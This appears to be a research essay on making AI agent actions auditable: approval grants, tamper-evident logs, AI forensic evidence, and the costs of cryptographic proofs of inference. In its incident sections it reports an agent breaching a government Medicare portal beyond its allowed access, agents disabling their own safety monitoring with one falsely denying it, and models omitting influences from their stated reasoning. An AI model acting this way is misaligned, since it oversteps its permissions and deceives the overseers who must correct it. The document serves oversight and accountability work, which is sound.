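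Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email. A policy check stops it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or trying to get around the policy.

For policy checkability, they prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied. Suppose payments above €10,000 need two different approvers, but the log records only that approvals took place. Even with a million entries, an auditor could not tell whether the same person approved a payment twice.

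Their integrity scale runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures. It doesn't measure completeness, and even the top level gives an outsider little assurance if the operator holds the signing key.

Nian and colleagues argue that an operator has to work on these dimensions at several stages. Before deployment, engineers can scan the code for actions that leave no record. During a run, a gateway can check and record each action. Afterwards, an investigator can use only the evidence that survives.

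The researchers tested one way to recover missing information, by hiding statistical signals in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. On a separate measure, after they removed every label identifying the agents, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. Even this method needs preparation, because someone has to add the signals while the agents are writing.

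They also propose an Auditability Card, a short form where a developer discloses how a system meets each dimension and what happens if its logs go missing. A buyer could request one before signing a contract. The evidence for the framework comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet fully audited any system.

### One claim about emails, five sets of evidence

In October 2026 Zhao extended this work from single actions to claims about many actions. He calls a claim *auditable* when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it does not specify these four things.

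Zhao's main example builds on the case of the agent that emailed an attachment after a confirmation in its chat window. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without naming a policy, period or records. Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires each of these emails to fall within a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

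The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. Readers of a favourable verdict should therefore check that the audited claim still resembles the advertised one.

Three sets of records are available. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server records grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. Zhao then considers what an auditor could conclude from different evidence:

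| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded an earlier approval | This email complied |
| C | The agent's interface recorded a confirmation and the gateway recorded delivery, but the complete server log has no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
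| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway recorded four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In State A, the settings show that the agent could email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. That helps in judging the risk, but settings don't record what the agent sent.

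State B is an example of a good match. The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway recorded its delivery one second after that. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent for it. To support the March claim, the auditor would still need a match for every other email.

In State D, Zhao would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping, but not as a violation of P-7.

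The fourth email in State E looks suspicious, especially because the server has no grant for it. But the gateway recorded only the account that sent it, which a person might also have used. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email. The clinic's plan gives the agent its own bank login for the same reason.

Without the email in State C, the March claim would be undecidable until someone resolved States D and E and matched the remaining emails.

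*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) suggests a way to notice losses like the one in State D. Each record carries identifiers for related records, so a reader can see that one is missing and doesn't mistake the gap for a period without actions. In tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the software never ruled out an action that had taken place when it was given incomplete sets of records. Tallam works for a company that sells AI software, and the tests used Tallam's own implementation. The identifiers can't reveal an action that no record mentions.

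### Why a click is not an authorisation

The confirmation in State C is a username and a time that the agent's own interface wrote. The same line could appear if an interface fault created it, or if the agent changed the attachment after the person clicked. An auditor with only the agent's log cannot rule out either possibility.

A grant is stronger evidence because a separate server records it before the email leaves, along with the recipient and the attachment's hash. If the agent changed the attachment after the grant was recorded, the gateway's hash would no longer match the recorded one.

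Zhao extends the two-histories argument to approvals. If a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, a sound rule can return "supported" only if independent records show all those approvals. The proof assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner, so it doesn't cover approvals made with a stolen password.

The verdict in State C establishes only that the email broke P-7, and the person may well have wanted to send it. A grant also doesn't show that the approver understood what they were approving. Zhao warns that asking for approval of every action may encourage people to click without thinking, and he prefers grants that cover a limited batch of actions.

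Zhao constructed all the records in this example for teaching, without running an agent, and writes, "We did not test the method." He suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict. Until someone runs this test, the method is a well-reasoned checklist, and nobody knows how often auditors would apply it correctly.

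### Evidence that disappears first

A plan for evidence also has to account for how long each kind of record lasts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun address this in a process model for AI forensics, published in August 2026. They divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describe how each phase depends on whether the investigator has the model, its deployment records or only its inputs and outputs.

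Investigators of ordinary computers use an order of volatility, which tells them to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems:

| Order | Evidence | What limits its recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the GPU or other AI chip | The chip may overwrite it during or between requests |
| 2 | Full text given to the model | Usually lost after the request unless someone logged it |
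| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Someone must already be capturing them |
| 4 | Memory of the server and the agent's software | Tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | The operator must have switched them on |
| 6 | Documents the system can retrieve | They change, so investigators need a dated copy |
| 7 | The agent's saved actions and memory | Not all software saves them |
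| 8 | Model weights | Usually only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Usually only the original developer has them |

The evidence near the top of the table disappears quickly, and much of the evidence near the bottom lasts but belongs to someone else, so the person harmed is often the least able to find the cause. The second row matters most for the clinic. The full text of the March request would show whether it included the fraudster's email, but only if someone saved that text in March.

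Lack of access also makes evidence harder to preserve. In the hypothetical case of the fraudulent financial assistant, the regulator saves the assistant's answers and the reported version number, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a timestamped and verifiable link between an observed action and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Proofs of inference and signed hardware receipts each provide only part of this link.

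Their workflow starts by establishing the investigator's access, because that access determines which conclusions the report can support. They describe it as a first scaffold and have not evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

### Fixing in advance what an investigation can conclude

HANSARD, also from August 2026, ties later findings more strictly to earlier preparation. The operator publishes a *readiness profile* in advance, which contains the signed list of channels and states how long the operator will keep the records and what will trigger an alarm. Recorders outside the agents then log calls to models and tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory and the delegation of tasks.

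Sardianos and colleagues assign every finding to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may conclude | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the trace | Nothing beyond a hypothesis | None |
| E1 | Sealed records with proofs of integrity and completeness for the listed channels | What the recorders captured | Recorders and a list of channels |
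| E2 | E1, plus replays that test what would have happened otherwise | What caused the harm | Saved settings, model versions and tool results |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders under separate organisations | Which person or organisation was behind the agent | Standing agreements between those organisations |

An investigator can't reach a higher tier later if the operator never made the preparations. These are the researchers' own rules, and a court could hold the firm responsible on less evidence. The clinic could also show that a payment lacked an approval without replaying anything, since that claim is about compliance rather than cause.

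The replays are meant to deal with what Sardianos and colleagues call *attribution laundering*, in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that none of them seems decisive. An investigator reruns the incident without certain agents and measures how far the probability of harm falls. If v(A) is the fall after removing all the agents, and v({a}) is the fall after removing only agent a, the measure is

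ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

Suppose either of two agents would have sent the €18,400 if the other had not. Removing both prevents the payment but removing only one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Now suppose one agent copies the account number and the other sends the money. Removing either prevents the payment, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the combination of agents caused the harm.

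A high value doesn't indicate that anyone planned it that way, because engineers often run duplicate agents for reliability, and these would also produce a high value. Nobody has calibrated the measure on real incidents. Replays may not be valid for a closed model that its provider can change without notice, and in that case Sardianos and colleagues would withhold tier E2. They have designed HANSARD but have not built it or worked out whether an operator could afford it.

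### What the preparation costs

Most of the cost comes before any dispute. Engineers have to route important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, and give all records of the same action a shared identifier. The clinic and the firm would need an approval service, a separate bank login for the agent and an agreement about who may see the records. A company has more reason to pay for this if failing to produce evidence could create a legal presumption against it.

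Gateways add little delay. The one that Nian and colleagues tested took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would generate about 120 false alarms for someone to deal with. A gateway that fails may also stop all payments, and an operator who lets the agent bypass it meanwhile creates a gap in the evidence.

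Storage is cheaper if the operator separates content from hashes. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years and the content for a shorter time. Tallam points out that an operator who deletes old records must either keep their hashes and the proofs that connect those hashes to the rest of the log, or accept that nobody can check the integrity of the part of the log from before a certain date.

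A second set of records also gives intruders and curious employees another place to find private information. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields used in the decision rule, with limits on access and retention. For the clinic, these fields would be the supplier, account number, amount, approver and time, but not the text of any emails.

Staff have to compare the records regularly and follow up every mismatch. If the firm in Zhao's example noticed the fourth email only after a complaint, it might no longer be able to find out who sent it. None of these designs includes a measurement of how much staff time this takes.

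### Where a plan can fail

Designers have to foresee which questions the evidence will need to answer. The clinic's plan would settle whether the manager had approved an account, but not why the agent chose it or whether the agent had leaked patients' details. The firm could record more to prepare for other disputes, but that would reduce privacy further. Some rules are also hard to check because they depend on meaning. For example, Nian and colleagues can't yet determine from structured records whether an agent has disclosed information that could identify a customer.

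People then have to follow the procedure. In Zhao's example, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the server's log, and a shared account made it impossible to identify a sender. The clinic's manager could undermine the plan by approving an urgent payment in a chat window because that was quicker.

Naming who writes each record doesn't stop anyone from changing it. In Zhao's example, the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all belong to the same firm. He assumes that the teams running the server and gateway are independent of the team running the agent, but an outsider might not accept this, since one executive could have authority over all three. The agent's log has a hash chain and signatures, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint. An outsider would have better evidence if the server and gateway also sent regular checkpoints to another organisation. The clinic's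 plan depends less on trusting a single company, because the bank writes one record and both sides receive signed copies of the other record.

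## What do the tools cost, and which disputes do they settle?

The clinic's plan is cheap partly because its agent pays only a few bills a day. A service that answers a million requests a day has to be more selective about what evidence it produces, because producing the most thorough evidence would cost far more than producing the answers.

### The daily bill for a million requests

Suppose a company serves the open model Qwen2.5-32B and handles a million requests a day, each with 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

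- A GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg uses.
- As in Solberg's tests, the model generates only 16 of the 4,096 tokens. Longer answers would cost more to serve.
- Each GPU handles one request at a time. Real services handle many at once, which lowers the cost of serving.
- Each request produces one log entry, and a token takes up about four bytes of text.
- Only 10,000 requests a day lead to a payment or another action that needs a designed record.
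- A false alarm takes an employee one minute to dismiss, at $40 an hour.

By Solberg's timings, ordinary FP8 software takes about 1.06 seconds to answer such a request. Serving a million requests a day therefore takes 294 GPU-hours and costs about $740. The table shows what each kind of evidence adds.

| Evidence | Added cost per day | Added storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Under a minute of processor time, plus $23 if anchored on a secondary blockchain network | 0.5 GB |
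| TEE with a signed receipt for each answer | $30 to $65 | Up to 1 GB |
| Rerunning one request in 1,000 | $1.30 | 16 GB, to keep the text of every request |
| Proving one request in 1,000 | $64 | 141 GB |
| Proving every request | $64,000 | 141 TB |
| Designed records for 10,000 actions | $80 of staff time | A few megabytes |

The log figures scale up the measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, with one published hash for every 100 entries. Publishing the same hashes on Ethereum itself would cost about $69,000 a day, more than it would cost to prove every answer. Sending signed checkpoints to a customer would cost almost nothing.

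The TEE estimate uses the 4% to 8% throughput loss that Chrapek and Copik measured on a different GPU, and assumes that protected GPUs cost no more to rent. The added cost would be more than $400 with the untuned software that Asad and Grunseid tested.

The rerun estimate uses Sable's integer model, which takes 1.86 seconds per request and gives exactly the same answer each time. Rerunning the ordinary model would cost less, but the auditor would need statistical tests to interpret a mismatch.

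Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents and take up 134.8 MiB per request, so proving a million requests a day would cost the company $64,000 a day. It would need about 1,070 GPUs running day and night, compared with 12 to serve the answers. Keeping the proofs for six months would require about 25,000 TB of storage, which would add $17,000 a day at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month. Solberg found that proving four requests together reduces the cost to 4.4 cents each, or $44,000 a day, and more than halves the storage.

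None of the published designs includes a staffing cost, so the last row is the least certain. It covers only the two hours a day needed to dismiss 120 false alarms, based on the error rate of the gateway that Nian and colleagues tested. It leaves out the engineers who build the gateway and the people who approve payments. If the company sent all one million requests through the gateway, it would get 12,000 false alarms a day, which would take 200 hours and $8,000 to dismiss.

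### Proving only the disputed answer

A company doesn't need to prove every answer to settle disputes about single answers. Sable's integer model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and seed, so Sable can wait for a complaint and then prove that one answer for 6.4 cents. A proof made in April is as convincing as one made in March, because neither shows when the model ran.

Before any dispute, the company would still have to publish the commitment to its weights and keep the prompt, seed and answer, and the customer would need a signed copy of all three. The company would also have to serve the integer model to everyone, because it can't know which answer a customer will dispute. By Solberg's timings, serving this slower model raises the cost from about $740 to $1,290 a day. Being able to prove any answer would therefore cost the company about $550 a day and make its answers less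 accurate.

A thousand random checks a day could expose regular substitution, but a particular disputed answer has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being checked.

These estimates don't carry over to a closed model, because Sable's proofs reveal the model's weights. A customer or auditor who collected a thousand proofs a day would have enough to recover the weights in about 20 days. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it would prove only one token per request, over a shorter text. A million such proofs would take about 108 H100 GPUs a day and fill 19 TB. Pogorelec reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, so at a million requests a day the company would need a new commitment about every 16 days.

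### Which tool settles which dispute

In the table, "designed records" means records that the parties chose in advance and that several independent writers keep, with copies or checkpoints on both sides. The parties can combine them with any of the other tools, but their column shows what they achieve alone.

| Dispute | Log with outside checkpoints | Proof of inference | TEE with receipts | Sandbox with boundary records | Designed records |
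|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited log | Yes | Only an edited reply | Only an edited reply | Partly | Yes |
| Omitted action | No | No | No | Yes, on recorded channels | Yes, on recorded channels |
| Substituted model | No | Yes | Yes, if the hardware is secure | No | No |
| Forged approval | Only if added later | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Wrong configuration | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they include it |
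| Reason for the action | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cause of the harm | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

A proof or a receipt can expose an edited log only if the edit changed the model's reply, so neither would show that someone had added a confirmation under the manager's name.

Boundary records reveal an edit to the log when they contain the same event. If the firm changed the payment's destination in its log, the bank's entry would contradict it. But the bank has no copy of the manager's messages, so its records would not reveal an edit to those.

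A sandbox can record that the agent contacted the AI company's server, but not which model answered. A contract can name the model and both sides can sign each request, but these records can't show which model answered either, because only the provider sees the computation. The contract is more useful if it gives an auditor the right to rerun stored requests.

A log with checkpoints would preserve a forged approval that the harness generated that day. A gateway outside the agent's control provides better evidence, but it may link the payment only to a general instruction from the manager. If she had signed an approval that included the account number, her signature would settle whether she approved the payment to that account, unless someone had stolen her key.

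"Wrong configuration" covers several mistakes, such as an outdated system prompt, a payment limit of €20,000 instead of €2,000, or access to a mailbox the agent didn't need. A proof shows which weights and prompt were used, but not which payment limit applied. A TEE measures the software at launch and may miss settings that load later. A sandbox records only its own settings. Designed records can cover all of these mistakes if every logged action includes the version of each setting.

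### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

No tool in the table establishes why a model acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The firm could log that text, seal it in a hash chain and ask the AI company to prove that the model wrote it. These steps would show that the text is genuine, but the text might still leave out something that influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the model left something out.

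Experiments on the input provide better evidence. An auditor could run the March request many times with and without the fraudulent email. If the model chose the fraudster's account only when the email was present, the email very probably caused the choice, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. This test requires the full text of the request and the same model. It identifies an input that mattered but doesn't explain how the model used it.

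The cause of the harm is a wider question, because the email could cause harm only if nobody stopped the payment. A log gives the order of events, boundary records show what the agent read and sent, and a proof can rule out an error in the model's computation. A TEE receipt adds little beyond the origin of the reply. People still have to judge whether the firm should have filtered its mail or the manager should have phoned the supplier.

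### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on emails that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

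OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

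More cryptography would not have shortened the delay. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the breach in August, but apparently nobody had examined them earlier. A proof of inference would not have helped either, because OpenAI accepted that its model was responsible.

A sandbox with a list of allowed sites might have helped, but an engineer could reasonably have put the portal on that list, since it published health statistics and the agent was researching health spending. The sandbox would also have needed to inspect what the agent sent and raise an alarm when a request went beyond ordinary use of the site.

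Records matter more for OpenAI's next statement to the agency, an email reporting "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records" or deleted data. The company based this negative claim on its own review. The agency could test it by comparing OpenAI's record of the agent's traffic with the portal's server logs, if it still had them after 83 days. A request that appeared only in the server logs would show that OpenAI's record was incomplete.

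The server logs might not be reliable on their own, because the agent had been able to run instructions and create a file on that server. Copies on another machine would be better evidence. Depositing a checkpoint of OpenAI's records with an outside party in June would also have ruled out later edits, but not gaps in the records.

Part of the failure had nothing to do with the records. A plan like the one Sardianos and colleagues propose would have specified in advance what triggers an alarm. OpenAI would also have needed a deadline for telling the victim and a better contact than a public inbox.

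### An agent that denied what it had done

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied having done so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

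A hash chain over the agent's messages would have preserved the false denial, and a proof of inference would have shown that OpenAI's model wrote it. But to expose the denial, an investigator needs a record of changes to the monitoring system, kept where the agent cannot edit it. A single entry in that record would be enough to refute the agent.

Blocking the agents from changing the monitoring system would have been better still, since an agent that writes code rarely needs that permission. If a task did need such a change, OpenAI could have required a separate approval that named the exact alert and the new setting. According to ABC News, the agents had treated routine instructions as permission, which would have been much harder to defend if a specific approval had been required.

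The case also supports the "No" entries for the reason behind an action. OpenAI has the model's weights, the agents' instructions and whatever its own systems recorded, far more than any customer could obtain, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that the company still had no satisfying explanation.

Both cases favour designed records and restrictions, but the sample is biased. OpenAI disclosed both cases itself and did not dispute which model had acted. A customer who was secretly given a cheaper model would probably never find out, so model substitution is less likely to become a public incident.

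### The case for cryptography first

Designed records depend on at least one writer whom both sides believe. The clinic has its bank, but no outside party records what an AI company runs on its own GPUs. Anthropic points out that even a high-quality answer is poor evidence of which model wrote it, and that a routing service or an attacker, rather than the developer, may have swapped the model. Without a proof, anyone checking a closed model has to trust the provider, an auditor with access to the weights, or the hardware maker.

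Providers have their own reasons to want proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that verifiable inference could protect a developer against insiders who tamper with a model after deployment. The workshop's participants thought that proving a model's version would be commercially useful and technically feasible.

Rival states trust each other even less. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that agreements on dangerous technologies are only declarations without technical verification. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 with no system for checking compliance. They also object to relying on secure hardware, because a few companies own the designs and an international agreement shouldn't depend on trusting any one company's supply chain.

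Their proposal covers a model's training instead of its answers. The developer first publishes hashes of the training data, the starting weights and the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and an auditor can demand a proof that randomly chosen steps followed the procedure. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a working prototype would take about three years to build. Nobody has built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts architectures or reinforcement learning, both common in leading models.

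Proofs may also become cheaper. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was in 2024, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Another improvement of that size would cut the daily cost of proving a million requests from $64,000 to between $1,000 and $1,600, roughly what it costs to serve them with Sable.

### The case for design first

A proof is valuable only if it covers the disputed fact, and many disputes concern facts outside the model. Neither OpenAI case depended on whether a computation was correct. In the clinic's case, a proof could show that the model was not at fault, but not whether the manager approved the account. Designed records, which use ordinary signatures, access controls and copies, are also available now.

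Even the proposals for rival states depend on independent monitoring in the right place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the auditor to install a device that records the traffic between the developer's machines. Without it, they explain, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The device cannot record traffic inside a single machine. The successful nuclear and chemical weapons treaties they cite rely heavily on declarations and inspectors.

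*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also combines cryptography with institutions. One of its sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and other countries would require developers to file cryptographic commitments to every saved version of a model, and to the software around it, with at least one independent body. Another would require approval of each system before deployment, even inside the company. A commitment can establish that the deployed system is the approved one, but someone still has to decide which systems to approve.

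Design alone depends on independent writers, who may not exist or may not stay independent. Two states, for example, may not agree on any inspector. In such cases, more careful planning cannot replace a proof.

### An order for building them

The order in which an operator adopts these tools should depend partly on what the parties could still do after a dispute begins. They cannot go back and create a missing record or publish a commitment at an earlier date. They can often produce a proof later, if the model's arithmetic is exact and they kept the inputs. An operator should therefore start with records and commitments, which take few resources and must be made in advance, and leave resource-intensive proofs until someone needs them.

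The clinic and the firm should therefore limit what the agent can reach, require signed approvals for new accounts, and exchange a checkpoint every evening. They should also ask the AI company to sign each request and reply. If the company later offers proofs, those signed copies will establish which prompt and answer a proof has to cover.

A provider of a closed model can publish commitments to its weights and system prompts now, and let an independent auditor rerun a sample of its answers. It should also invest in proofs early, because customers have no independent record of what happens on its servers. States that may one day want an agreement have even more reason to start early, because they could not negotiate credible limits that depend on a method still three years from a prototype.
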